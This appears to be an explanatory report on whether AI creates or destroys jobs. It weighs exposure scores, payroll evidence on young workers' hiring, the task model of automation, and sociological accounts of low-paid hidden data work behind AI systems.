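# Is AI creating or destroying jobs? Job losses, hidden data work and the net effect

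## The question and the terms it needs

Economists, AI companies, trade unions and sociologists disagree about how artificial intelligence affects employment. The debate is partly about the jobs AI may be removing, especially the office jobs in which graduates start their careers, and partly about the work that goes into AI itself. People label the data that AI systems learn from, and rank and check what those systems produce, often for low pay and with little security. Any assessment of whether AI creates or destroys jobs on balance has to consider both.

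Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made one of the strongest claims about job losses. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column on the American news site, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In June 2026, a year into that forecast, the US rate was 4.2%, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

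Sociologists who study how companies make AI start with the workers who produce it. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a report on Egyptians who take small tasks from online platforms, argues that famous, well-paid engineers are a small fraction of AI's workforce and that underpaid, precarious workers do most of the labour. The German development agency GIZ (2026) writes of millions of such workers, concentrated in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Miceli and Dinika call this labour "invisible by design" in *Data Workers’ Inquiry*, a project in which the workers themselves do the research.

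AI can create and destroy jobs at the same time. A company can close a customer-service team in Ohio because a chatbot now answers the questions, while the chatbot's maker pays people in Nairobi to grade its answers. Whether total employment rises or falls depends on how many people each change affects and how many hours they work.

Data work is human work that produces, labels, ranks, checks or corrects the data and outputs of AI systems, and data workers are the people who do it. Some are employees of an outsourcing firm, a company hired to do another company's work. Others find work on a data work platform, a website that gives paid labelling, rating or writing tasks to people it treats as contractors. Hidden labour is data work that users do not see and AI companies seldom disclose.

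### Jobs, people and hours

A gross employment effect counts only the jobs lost, or only the jobs created. The net effect is jobs created minus jobs lost, and it can differ enormously from the gross effect. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will cause large and often unpleasant gross disruption, and equally confident that it will not cause lasting mass unemployment. Economists explain the difference between gross and net effects by several opposing forces: machines take over tasks (the displacement effect), cheaper production makes people buy more (the productivity effect), and new tasks appear that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

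The count also depends on the unit used. A job is a position, usually with one employer. A person with some earnings is anyone who was paid at all in the period. International statistical standards count someone as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. Full-time equivalents are the total hours worked divided by the hours of one full-time job, so that part-time work can be added up.

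Suppose that 100 call-centre jobs of 40 hours a week end in country A and 400 people in country B start labelling data for 10 hours a week each.

| | Country A | Country B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | −100 | +400 | +300 |
| Hours a week | −4,000 | +4,000 | 0 |
| Full-time equivalents | −100 | +100 | 0 |

A minister in country A could truthfully report 100 lost jobs, and a platform's press officer could truthfully report 400 new workers. Employment in full-time equivalents has not changed, but if the labellers earn a fifth of the call-centre hourly wage, total wages have fallen by four fifths.

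### What an exposure score measures

Researchers can't observe in advance which jobs AI will change, so they rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use AI to do. The ranking usually starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the scores that others reuse most. Most of the team then worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. For each of 19,265 tasks, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would cut the time a person needs by at least half without loss of quality. A task is labelled E1 if the model alone could do that, E2 if it would take further software built around the model, and E0 if the saving would fall short even with that software.

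The headline figure depends on how much E2 tasks count. Take an occupation with ten equal tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its exposure is 20% if only E1 counts, 40% if E2 counts for half, which is the weight Eloundou and colleagues prefer, and 60% if E2 counts in full. By the human raters' labels, the share of US workers with over half their tasks exposed is 3% if only E1 counts, about 19% if E2 counts for half, and up to 49% if E2 counts in full. With E2 at half weight, about 80% of workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, call the 19% and 80% figures the most widely cited estimate in the debate.

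GPT-4 rated the tasks in parallel with the authors and contract annotators who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. Those annotators were data workers, but O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, as Lund and colleagues point out. Anyone who uses it to find the jobs at risk will therefore miss these jobs, on which AI depends.

Anthropic based a different kind of score on records of what people ask its model, Claude, to do. It counts a task as covered if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible and Claude's traffic includes enough work-related requests for it. Tasks that Claude does on its own get full weight, and tasks in which it helps a person get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. In computing and mathematical occupations, the feasible share of tasks is 94% and the covered share is 33%. Computer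 programmers have the highest score of any single occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, work in occupations that score zero.

This measure leaves out whatever people do with other companies' products, such as the specialised legal services that lawyers often use. Theoretical scores have the opposite fault of including tasks for which nobody uses AI. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match showed any use by Anthropic's measure. They also note that the measure depends partly on the 2023 ratings, since a task that Eloundou and colleagues marked E0 scores zero however often people bring it to Claude. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed its users in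 the spring, they said that AI could do more of their work than the usage score for their occupation implied.

The theoretical scores also disagree with one another. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the O\*NET tasks. Whether their index showed more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores depended on how much credit they gave E2 tasks, "a choice that no data can settle". Lund and colleagues describe a test by Yin and colleagues, who gave the 2023 instructions to three models current in early 2026 and got average scores that differed 3.6-fold. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work.

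Even a perfectly accurate score would show only where AI can save time, not how many jobs will be lost, because employers decide what to do with the time saved. An accounting firm that prepares a tax return in half the time could halve its staff, or cut its prices and prepare twice as many returns. Eloundou and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, and that they do not predict how fast anyone will adopt the technology. A job also combines several tasks. If AI handles nine out of ten and the tenth needs a person, the employer still needs people, though perhaps fewer of them.

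People have read too much into such lists before. Anthropic notes that a prominent attempt to measure which jobs could move abroad marked roughly a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had seen healthy growth. Software development may be a current example. AI has changed that work more than most, but Berger observes that developers' share of US employment rose over the year to October 2026.

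The scores carry some information. Anthropic compared its own with the US government's job projections to 2034 and found that projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of extra coverage. This relationship is slight, and the scores of Eloundou and colleagues showed no such relationship. Frank and colleagues, as summarised by Lund and colleagues, found that no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a blend of five older and newer scores accounted for about 30% of the variation in that risk between occupations.

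### Comparing workers before and after late 2022

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. Total employment since then has moved with interest rates, the aftermath of the pandemic and trade policy, so a change in the total is weak evidence of AI's effect. Economists instead group workers by how exposed their occupations are to AI, then check whether a measure such as unemployment changed more in the exposed group than in the other after late 2022.

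Suppose unemployment rises from 3.0% to 3.9% among exposed workers and from 5.0% to 5.5% among unexposed workers. The exposed group's rise is 0.4 percentage points larger, and that difference is the estimate of AI's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without AI, unemployment would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

Anthropic ran this comparison on the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. It found that the gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with zero exposure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. This is a null result, which means the study found no clear effect but did not show that there is none. Anthropic estimates that its data would reveal a difference of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller one.

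Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, applied the same idea to employment in the records of ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had a 16% relative decline, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The 16% is a gap between groups, and part of it can come from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 16% of young people's jobs disappeared.

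A gap of this sort need not come from AI, because the groups already differed in many ways. In Anthropic's data, the most exposed workers earned 47% more than the unexposed, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. Shocks unrelated to AI can also open a gap. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the *less* exposed, whose jobs more often had to be done in person. A review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, lists other possible causes: over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs, and reliance on immigrant workers. The review also cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was public, and who think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does.

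Researchers can rule out some of these rival explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for shocks to individual firms, and their result held when they excluded technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. This answers the remote-work objection fairly well, but the objection about timing is harder to answer.

The method can also miss real losses. If AI reduced employment equally in both groups, the gap between them would not change. School leavers and graduates who never find a first job often have no recorded occupation, so they belong to neither group. Labellers in Kenya are also excluded, because the data come from American households and payrolls.

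### Who argues what

Technology executives have issued the loudest warnings, though Amodei's have varied. Lichtenberg traces the changes since the 2025 interview. Amodei's January 2026 essay described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he was milder, suggesting that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% to fill their time. In June he returned to the view that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accordingly recommends government responses for unemployment at roughly 5%, at 10% and at an unprecedented rate.

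Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact from AI on the US labour market so far, and that he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so both could be right, but only if the change comes late in that period and happens quickly.

Many economists outside the companies share McCrory's reading of the totals. Berger judges the average effect so far very small. The Brookings review calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. It also cautions against reassurance, because earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data. *AI & Jobs*, by TechEquity, an American group that campaigns for workers, sorted 28 of the studies that news articles cite most. Thirteen found or forecast significant displacement, thirteen found the matter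 unclear, and two expected new jobs to offset the losses. These counts are a poor guide to AI's actual effect, because over half of the thirteen pessimistic studies relied on an AI model's judgement of what AI can do, and so may share the same errors.

Unions and sociologists object that this discussion leaves out the workers who help produce AI. Kypraiou, Kgomo and colleagues (2025), several of whom belong to the African Content Moderators Union, set out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* to document the African workers who label data and screen content for companies in richer countries. The Communications Workers of America, a US union, argues in a report on American data workers that every part of AI production depends on human labour. It adds that researchers have begun to study such workers in the Global South but know less about those in the United States.

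## Two theories of what automation does to work

The economists and sociologists in this dispute start from different theories of automation, both older than ChatGPT. Most of the economists use a model in which machines take over some tasks, people keep others and new tasks appear. The sociologists argue that much of what looks like automation moves work to other, lower-paid people whom customers never see.

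### The task model

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to either people or machines. Their model includes the displacement, productivity and reinstatement effects.

A translation agency handles 800 documents a day. Each document takes ten steps of six minutes, or one hour, so the agency needs 100 translators working eight-hour days. Then it buys software that does three of the ten steps. The same 800 documents now take 560 hours of human work, enough for 70 translators, so the displacement effect is a loss of 30 jobs.

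The software costs less than the staff time it replaces, so the agency lowers its prices and customers send more documents. Suppose orders rise by 20%, to 960 a day. The seven remaining human steps now take 672 hours, enough work for 84 people, so the productivity effect brings back 14 jobs. The software also makes mistakes, so the agency adds a step in which someone checks its wording. Checking takes six minutes a document, which raises the total to 768 hours, or 96 people. The reinstatement effect therefore adds 12 jobs.

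The agency ends up with four fewer jobs. If orders had risen by 30%, it would have gained four.

| Change in jobs | Orders up 20% | Orders up 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect | −30 | −30 |
| Productivity effect | +14 | +21 |
| Reinstatement effect | +12 | +13 |
| Net effect | −4 | +4 |

The software is the same in both columns, and only the customers' response differs. The price of the software matters too. If it cost almost as much as the translators did, the agency could hardly cut its prices and orders would stay near 800. Even with the new checking step, there would be work for only 80 people. Economists call this a so-so technology, one that is good enough to replace people but not enough better to make anything much cheaper. If the saving is large, some of the new jobs appear outside the agency, because customers who pay less for translation spend the difference on other things.

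Acemoglu and Restrepo show that new tasks always raise the demand for labour. Automation may raise or lower it, because its displacement effect reduces demand while its productivity effect increases it. Using industry data for the United States, they found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. These changes came before generative AI.

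The model doesn't determine a forecast by itself, and economists who know it well disagree. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes a Wall Street Journal panel of 16 economists who all expected AI to raise productivity. Five of them forecast a net loss of jobs, eight forecast no change and two forecast growth. The five included Acemoglu, Restrepo and Chandar, who also co-authored the ADP payroll study. Chandar's reason was unusual, and it shows that a forecast of net job loss doesn't necessarily imply hardship. Over roughly 50 years, Chandar expects people to become rich enough that fewer of them choose to work.

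### A formula for one industry

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, worked out when an industry gains or loses jobs as its workers become more productive.

Let L be the number of workers and A the output of each, so that total output is A × L. Suppose that competition forces firms to pass on every saving to their customers. The price is then the labour cost of one unit, which is the wage divided by A, and if A doubles, the price halves. How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant, purchases grow in proportion to A^e. The number of workers needed is purchases divided by output per worker:

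L is proportional to A^e ÷ A = A^(e−1)

If e is above 1, purchases grow faster than output per worker and the industry hires. If e is below 1, the industry sheds jobs, and if e is 1, employment stays the same. The formula covers the displacement and productivity effects within one industry and leaves out new tasks and hiring in other industries. It holds wages and incomes fixed and assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them altogether. Bessen argues that complete replacement is rare.

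Bessen's main point is that e falls over an industry's life. In the early 19th century, according to VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, the average adult owned one set of clothing, so people bought much more cloth when it became cheaper. Over that century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption rose a hundredfold, so meeting demand would have taken more than three times as much labour. Growing incomes explain some of the extra demand. By the mid-20th century people had full closets, and further price cuts sold little extra cloth. American mills making broadwoven fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes the fall partly to trade but mostly to technology and changing demand.

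The same technology can therefore add jobs in one decade and remove them in another. When AI makes something cheaper, the effect on jobs depends partly on whether buyers want much more of it, like the people with one set of clothes, or already have enough, like the people with full closets. A small business that could never afford custom software may order a lot of it when the price drops, but few households would want a second tax return, however low the price.

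### What a 15% productivity gain does to jobs

One much-cited figure for A in the formula comes from the use of generative AI in customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software. The company introduced a tool built on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. The tool followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its maker had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

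The company introduced the tool in stages, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Two trainers had to give each agent a three-hour online session, and the budget covered only a limited number of agents. In an average team, 5% of the agents had the tool in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. Because of this staged introduction, the researchers could use difference-in-differences, with the agents who didn't have the tool as the comparison group.

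Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour, after allowing for differences between agents and for their growing experience. Without those adjustments the figure was 24%, because the company tended to give the tool to agents who were already better. They had been resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Chats became shorter, agents handled more of them at once, and customer satisfaction didn't change. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained 30%. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

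If A rises by 15%, employment becomes 1.15^(e−1) times its old level. That means about 7% fewer jobs if e is 0.5, no change if e is 1, and about 7% more if e is 1.5. A firm that cuts its price by only half the saving would need a much stronger response from customers to avoid losing jobs. With e at 1.5, it would still cut about 4% of them.

The study can't show which of these cases applies, because it measured A but not e. Customers of a software company usually pay for support as part of the product and ask for help when something goes wrong. Cheaper chats don't make software fail more often, which suggests that demand responds weakly and that jobs would be lost. But the company could spend the savings on shorter waits or offer chat to customers who never had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they had no data on wages, the firm's overall demand for labour or the skills of the people it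 hired. They think firms could hire more novices, now that novices learn so quickly, or could equally build systems that replace agents altogether.

Job losses in this industry would also be easy to miss. Industry estimates cited in the study suggest that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. At that rate a firm could shrink by 7% in about six weeks just by not replacing the people who left. The people affected would be applicants who never got an offer, and most of them wouldn't be American, since 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines.

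The 15% also doesn't apply everywhere. The tool dates from 2020 and only advised people, while companies now use chatbots that answer customers directly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the way the best agents work.

The tool helped beginners because it had learned from the chats of skilled colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if top agents increasingly follow its suggestions, later versions will have fewer original answers to learn from. An economist can treat the tool simply as a machine that raises output per worker, while a sociologist would also ask who produced the chats it learned from, and on what terms.

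### Leftover tasks and the people who do them

Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, spent five years studying people in the United States and India who do small online jobs for technology companies. Both worked at Microsoft, which runs one of the four platforms they studied. Their book, *Ghost Work* (2019), draws on more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses.

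In one of Gray and Suri's examples, an Uber driver shaves off his beard and his selfie no longer matches the photo on file. Uber's software suspends his account and sends both pictures through another company's platform to a woman in Hyderabad, who has to decide before a timer runs out whether they show the same man. She clicks "okay" and he picks up his passenger, who knows nothing about the check. Gray and Suri invented the woman, basing her on workers they had met, but the checks were real. They estimated that about one in every 100 American pickups involved one, or roughly 13,000 a day.

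From cases like this they draw a general argument about what they call automation's last mile, the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do. When engineers automate a job, the system fails on unusual cases, so the company pays people to handle those and to supply examples the system learns from. Once it has learned, those tasks disappear and the engineers move on to something harder, which produces new failures. "The desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans," they write. Gray had already described this pattern in a 2015 Social Media Collective blog post, *The paradox of automation's "last mile"*.

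Content moderation is an example of this cycle. Until social media became popular, hardly anyone needed people to sort through millions of strangers' photographs. Companies then built filters, but even as these improved, people still had to judge the pictures and phrases that the filters got wrong. Joan, who does this work in Houston through Amazon Mechanical Turk, makes about $40 in a ten-hour day. Kala, who has an engineering degree and works from her bedroom in Bangalore, can seldom find more than 15 hours of tasks a week. Gray and Suri don't regard such work as bad in itself. Many of the people they met wanted to choose their own hours and stay near their families, although many also had few alternatives.

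Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, goes further, arguing in *Waiting for robots* (2021) that full automation is a myth. He claims that researchers believe in job loss because they study how companies use AI and neglect how companies produce it. The article shares its title with his book, first published in French in 2019. In *My New Book ‘Waiting for Robots’ Is Out Now* (2025), he describes the English edition as updated for generative AI.

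Casilli argues that platforms break jobs into small standard tasks that almost anyone can do, and record each action as data. Taxi drivers, people who label images for a few cents and social media users all supply AI companies with data in this way. Uber used data from its drivers' trips to develop self-driving cars, while remote workers marked the pedestrians and traffic lights in the cars' camera images. People who solved Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles to prove they were human were also teaching software to read scanned books, and later to recognise street scenes for Google's sister company Waymo.

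This theory draws on an old idea that owners buy machines to make labour cheaper. Casilli cites David Ricardo, who in 1821 treated machinery as one of several ways to cut labour costs, alongside foreign trade and horses. Andrew Ure wrote in 1835 that machines simplify tasks so that skilled workers have to compete with cheaper ones. On this view, automation lowers the price of labour more than the amount. Casilli told Arets, in *The myth of automation*, that people are working more than ever, sometimes under worse conditions.

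Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined the word *heteromation* for any work that people do with machines for little or no pay while a company gets most of the benefit. Examples in Nardi and Ekbia (2017), *Automation and Heteromation*, include writing online reviews, labelling data on Mechanical Turk and scanning one's own groceries. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, they argue that designers used to aim for systems that kept people out, and later turned to systems that leave critical tasks to their users. People who had lost their work to automation were brought back on worse terms.

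The grocery example shows how this theory differs from the task model. Suppose a shop has 300 customers a day and a cashier spends two minutes scanning for each, which takes ten paid hours. After the shop installs self-service tills, each customer spends three minutes scanning, which takes 15 unpaid hours. Output per paid worker has risen, and an economist would record a displacement effect, but scanning now takes 50% more time, all of it unpaid.

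Nemer and Sobral's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025) applies the idea to current AI systems, which it describes as relying on badly paid people for content moderation, data labelling and fact-checking. But these writers use broad categories. A review of *Ghost Work* on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, points out that Gray and Suri sometimes include all sorts of platform workers. Uber drivers and shoppers at self-service tills aren't data workers, so evidence about one group doesn't automatically apply to another.

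### Where the theories conflict

The theories overlap more than their supporters' disagreement suggests. Data work fits the task model as a new task, like the checking step at the translation agency. Content moderators are the first example in Chandar's list of jobs that technology has created, and they are also Gray and Suri's main example. Casilli borrows the productivity effect, citing the economist David Autor on cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to open, so American banks hired more tellers.

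The two theories differ on what the new tasks are worth to the people who lose the old ones. In the task model, new tasks raise the demand for labour, but not necessarily in the country that lost the old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of new tasks from American industry data. If support jobs end in Ohio and labelling jobs start in Nairobi, American figures will show the displacement and Kenyan figures the reinstatement. This probably explains little of the American slowdown they found, which began long before the current demand for data work. The problem is more serious for the years since 2022, because a national study could show a net loss of jobs while total employment across the two countries rose.

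The model also does not guarantee that the new work pays what the old work did. The wage depends on how many people can do the task and how many employers want it done. A platform can recruit almost anyone with an internet connection, and Casilli writes that most of the people who do these small tasks live in low-income countries. Chandar argues that most adults in rich countries have to work to live, so if AI reduced the demand for labour, the effect would appear mainly in lower pay or shorter hours. Steady employment is therefore consistent with both Casilli's claim that work is getting worse and the view of many economists that little has happened. Figures for pay and hours would distinguish between these views much better than a count of people in work.

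Researchers also disagree about how long the new work lasts. Gray and Suri think that each task is temporary but that new ones keep coming. Casilli told Arets that data work is not a passing phase, because companies must keep retraining their systems, adapting them to new customers and checking them for errors. In the task model, a new task can last a month or a century. If the translation software could check its own wording, the agency's 12 or 13 checking jobs would disappear in another round of displacement. AI models already do some of the labelling that people used to do.

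This exposes the weakest part of the task model, its account of where new tasks come from. Acemoglu and Restrepo can show that new tasks raise the demand for labour, but not that enough of them will appear. If AI learned new tasks as fast as employers invented them, people would have no new work to move into. The usual reply, which Chandar makes, is that the demand for labour has grown since the industrial revolution despite constant automation, because production has always depended on some tasks that only people could do. That record deserves weight, but it comes from specialised machines such as the power loom, which could not learn the new jobs that cheap cloth created. A general-purpose AI may be able to learn many of the jobs that cheap AI creates. The model therefore explains past changes in employment much better than it predicts the next one.

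The hidden-labour theory has a different weakness, which is that nobody knows precisely how much work it uncovers. Gray and Suri describe 13,000 daily checks on Uber drivers. If each check took a minute, together they would take about 217 hours, a day's work for 27 people. At five minutes each, they would occupy 135 people. The work is real and its invisibility matters, but it employs very few people for a company of Uber's size. Gray and Suri admit that no reliable count of such workers exists. One reason is that the American survey of irregular work they consulted asked only about people's main jobs.

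Casilli told Arets that World Bank or Oxford estimates point to roughly 150 million data workers worldwide, and he gives their growing number as a reason to look critically at their working conditions. A headcount doesn't show how many hours they work. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Waiting for Robots*, he also cites low unemployment in Japan and South Korea, whose workplaces are heavily automated. But their populations are also ageing, which makes workers scarce, and low unemployment can coexist with heavy job losses in particular occupations. *Ghost Work* and Casilli's 2021 article also relied on limits that AI has since passed. Gray and Suri listed translating and captioning live video among the services that depend on human judgement, and software now does both.

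Their defenders can answer that the theory itself describes a moving frontier, and that people now do harder tasks for AI companies than labelling sofas. Casilli adds that the alarming forecasts count exposed tasks as lost jobs, when employers often give the worker new tasks. His point has some support. One well-known study put 47% of American jobs at risk, while a later one for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found only 9% of its members' jobs at high risk. Still, a moving frontier could give millions of people either full-time work or just an hour a week each.

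The uncertainty about the total matters for only some of Casilli's proposals. He wants to tax large technology companies to fund a basic income for data workers, and he rejects the label "robot tax" because he doesn't think robots replace workers. Testing that belief requires comparing jobs lost with jobs gained, and an estimate of the number of data workers covers only the gains. The case for paying data workers properly doesn't depend on that comparison.

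## Payroll records and the fall in hiring of young workers

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is removing jobs comes from payroll records, which show how many people employers pay each month and in which occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses these records to study young workers. The August 2026 revision added data up to June 2026 and replaced the headline figure of 16% with a simpler one, 19%.

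ADP runs the payrolls of firms that employ over 26 million Americans. The researchers follow a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They work out each person's occupation from the job title and sort occupations into five groups by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. About 30% of the records have no title, so where possible the researchers use the same worker's title from another month.

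Because the set of firms is fixed, the data don't count ADP's new customers as new jobs. But the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and their employment grew faster than employment in national statistics. The sample also has too many large firms, manufacturers and AI-exposed jobs, and too few shops and restaurants, to represent the whole economy.

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These totals don't suggest widespread job losses. But employment fell by about 2% among workers aged 22 to 25, while it rose in every older age group.

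### How the researchers get to 19%

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Like the earlier 16%, this figure is relative, not a count of lost jobs. The two most exposed groups accounted for about 57% of workers this age in November 2022, so 100 typical young workers divide as follows.

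| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Less exposed jobs | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| All | 100 | 98 | 110 |

The 19% is the 12-job gap between 51 and 63. Six of those jobs existed in 2022 and have since disappeared, and the other six were never added. Less exposed occupations added four jobs, so the age group as a whole lost two.

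A relative figure can be large even when nobody is out of work. Suppose five of the 100 take restaurant jobs because they can't find office jobs. The exposed occupations then have 52 workers and the others 48. Employment is down 9% in the exposed occupations and up 12% in the others, a relative gap of 18%, although all 100 people have jobs.

The successive headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% don't form a trend either, because the first two came from a model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. By the new method, the shortfall did widen, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, that the firm-adjusted estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data processing. This weakens one defence of the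 original result, that it held up after adjusting for shocks to individual firms.

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Something that harmed exposed occupations as a whole, such as a slump in demand for software, should also have hurt these older workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the fall in their employment hardly affects the totals.

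### Fewer hires, automated tasks and steady pay

An occupation can shrink because employers dismiss people or because they stop replacing those who leave. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed at all ages. Young workers' departure rate fell at least as much in jobs highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones, so dismissals don't explain the employment gap between them. The gap opened because hiring slowed more in the exposed jobs. Layoffs may matter in some places, since Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed, college-educated workers in California.

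A general hiring freeze could produce a similar gap without AI. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, while a warehouse worker may have started at 18. A freeze would therefore affect more of the young people heading for exposed jobs. The researchers found a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that the timing of entry doesn't fully explain the gap.

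The study's most direct evidence for AI's role concerns how people use it. Anthropic sorts requests to Claude into those that hand over a task, such as writing a finished program, and those that ask for help with one, such as commenting on a draft. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations where a larger share of requests handed over tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a common measure of how much occupations differ, went with a fall of about 10% at ages 22 to 25, and the link weakened steadily with age. Requests for help had no clear relationship with young people's employment and went with a gain of about 2% for workers aged 41 to 49.

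Interest rates wouldn't explain that pattern. But the usage data come from one company's customers, and the results for helpful use became mixed when the researchers switched to Anthropic's newer data. They also tested whether AI replaces textbook knowledge more readily than know-how gained on the job. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the share of workers with degrees.

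The gap for exposed young workers was widest in the states that use Claude most for their size. Their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% there, and by much less in the states that use it least. States with heavy use may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

Pay has changed little. Among newly hired young workers, starting pay after inflation had no clear relationship with exposure to AI. People who stayed in exposed jobs got slightly smaller pay rises, but this was true at every age. Employers seldom cut wages quickly, so a fall in demand may show up first as fewer jobs. The records also leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up more of workers' income in the jobs that AI affects most.

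### Technology firms, interest rates and remote work

The gap remains when the researchers leave out computing occupations, and it is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms. These checks matter because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could produce the gap without AI.

To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, then adjusted for other differences between occupations. These estimates use firms that ADP had served since 2018.

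| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Suitability for remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that rising interest rates explain the pattern better than AI does. Adjusting for rates changes almost nothing, because the occupations most sensitive to them include construction jobs, which have low AI exposure. But the adjustment may miss how the 2022 rises affected offices, because its measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries.

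Remote work might make young people harder to train and therefore less attractive to hire. Adjusting for it reduces the gap a little. Exposed occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, also lost young workers. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link with AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied that method as closely as they could on ADP data, remote work didn't account for much of the link, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the data.

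Adjusting for education matters most, halving the gap, and with all three adjustments the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The better figure is 18 if a degree mostly marks the kind of knowledge that AI has learned from text, because adjusting for education then removes part of AI's own effect. If graduates' prospects worsened for other reasons, such as lessons missed during the pandemic, 9 is better. Nobody can tell from these data which figure is right. Education can't be the whole explanation, though, because in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the jobs most exposed to AI also shrank while the least exposed grew.

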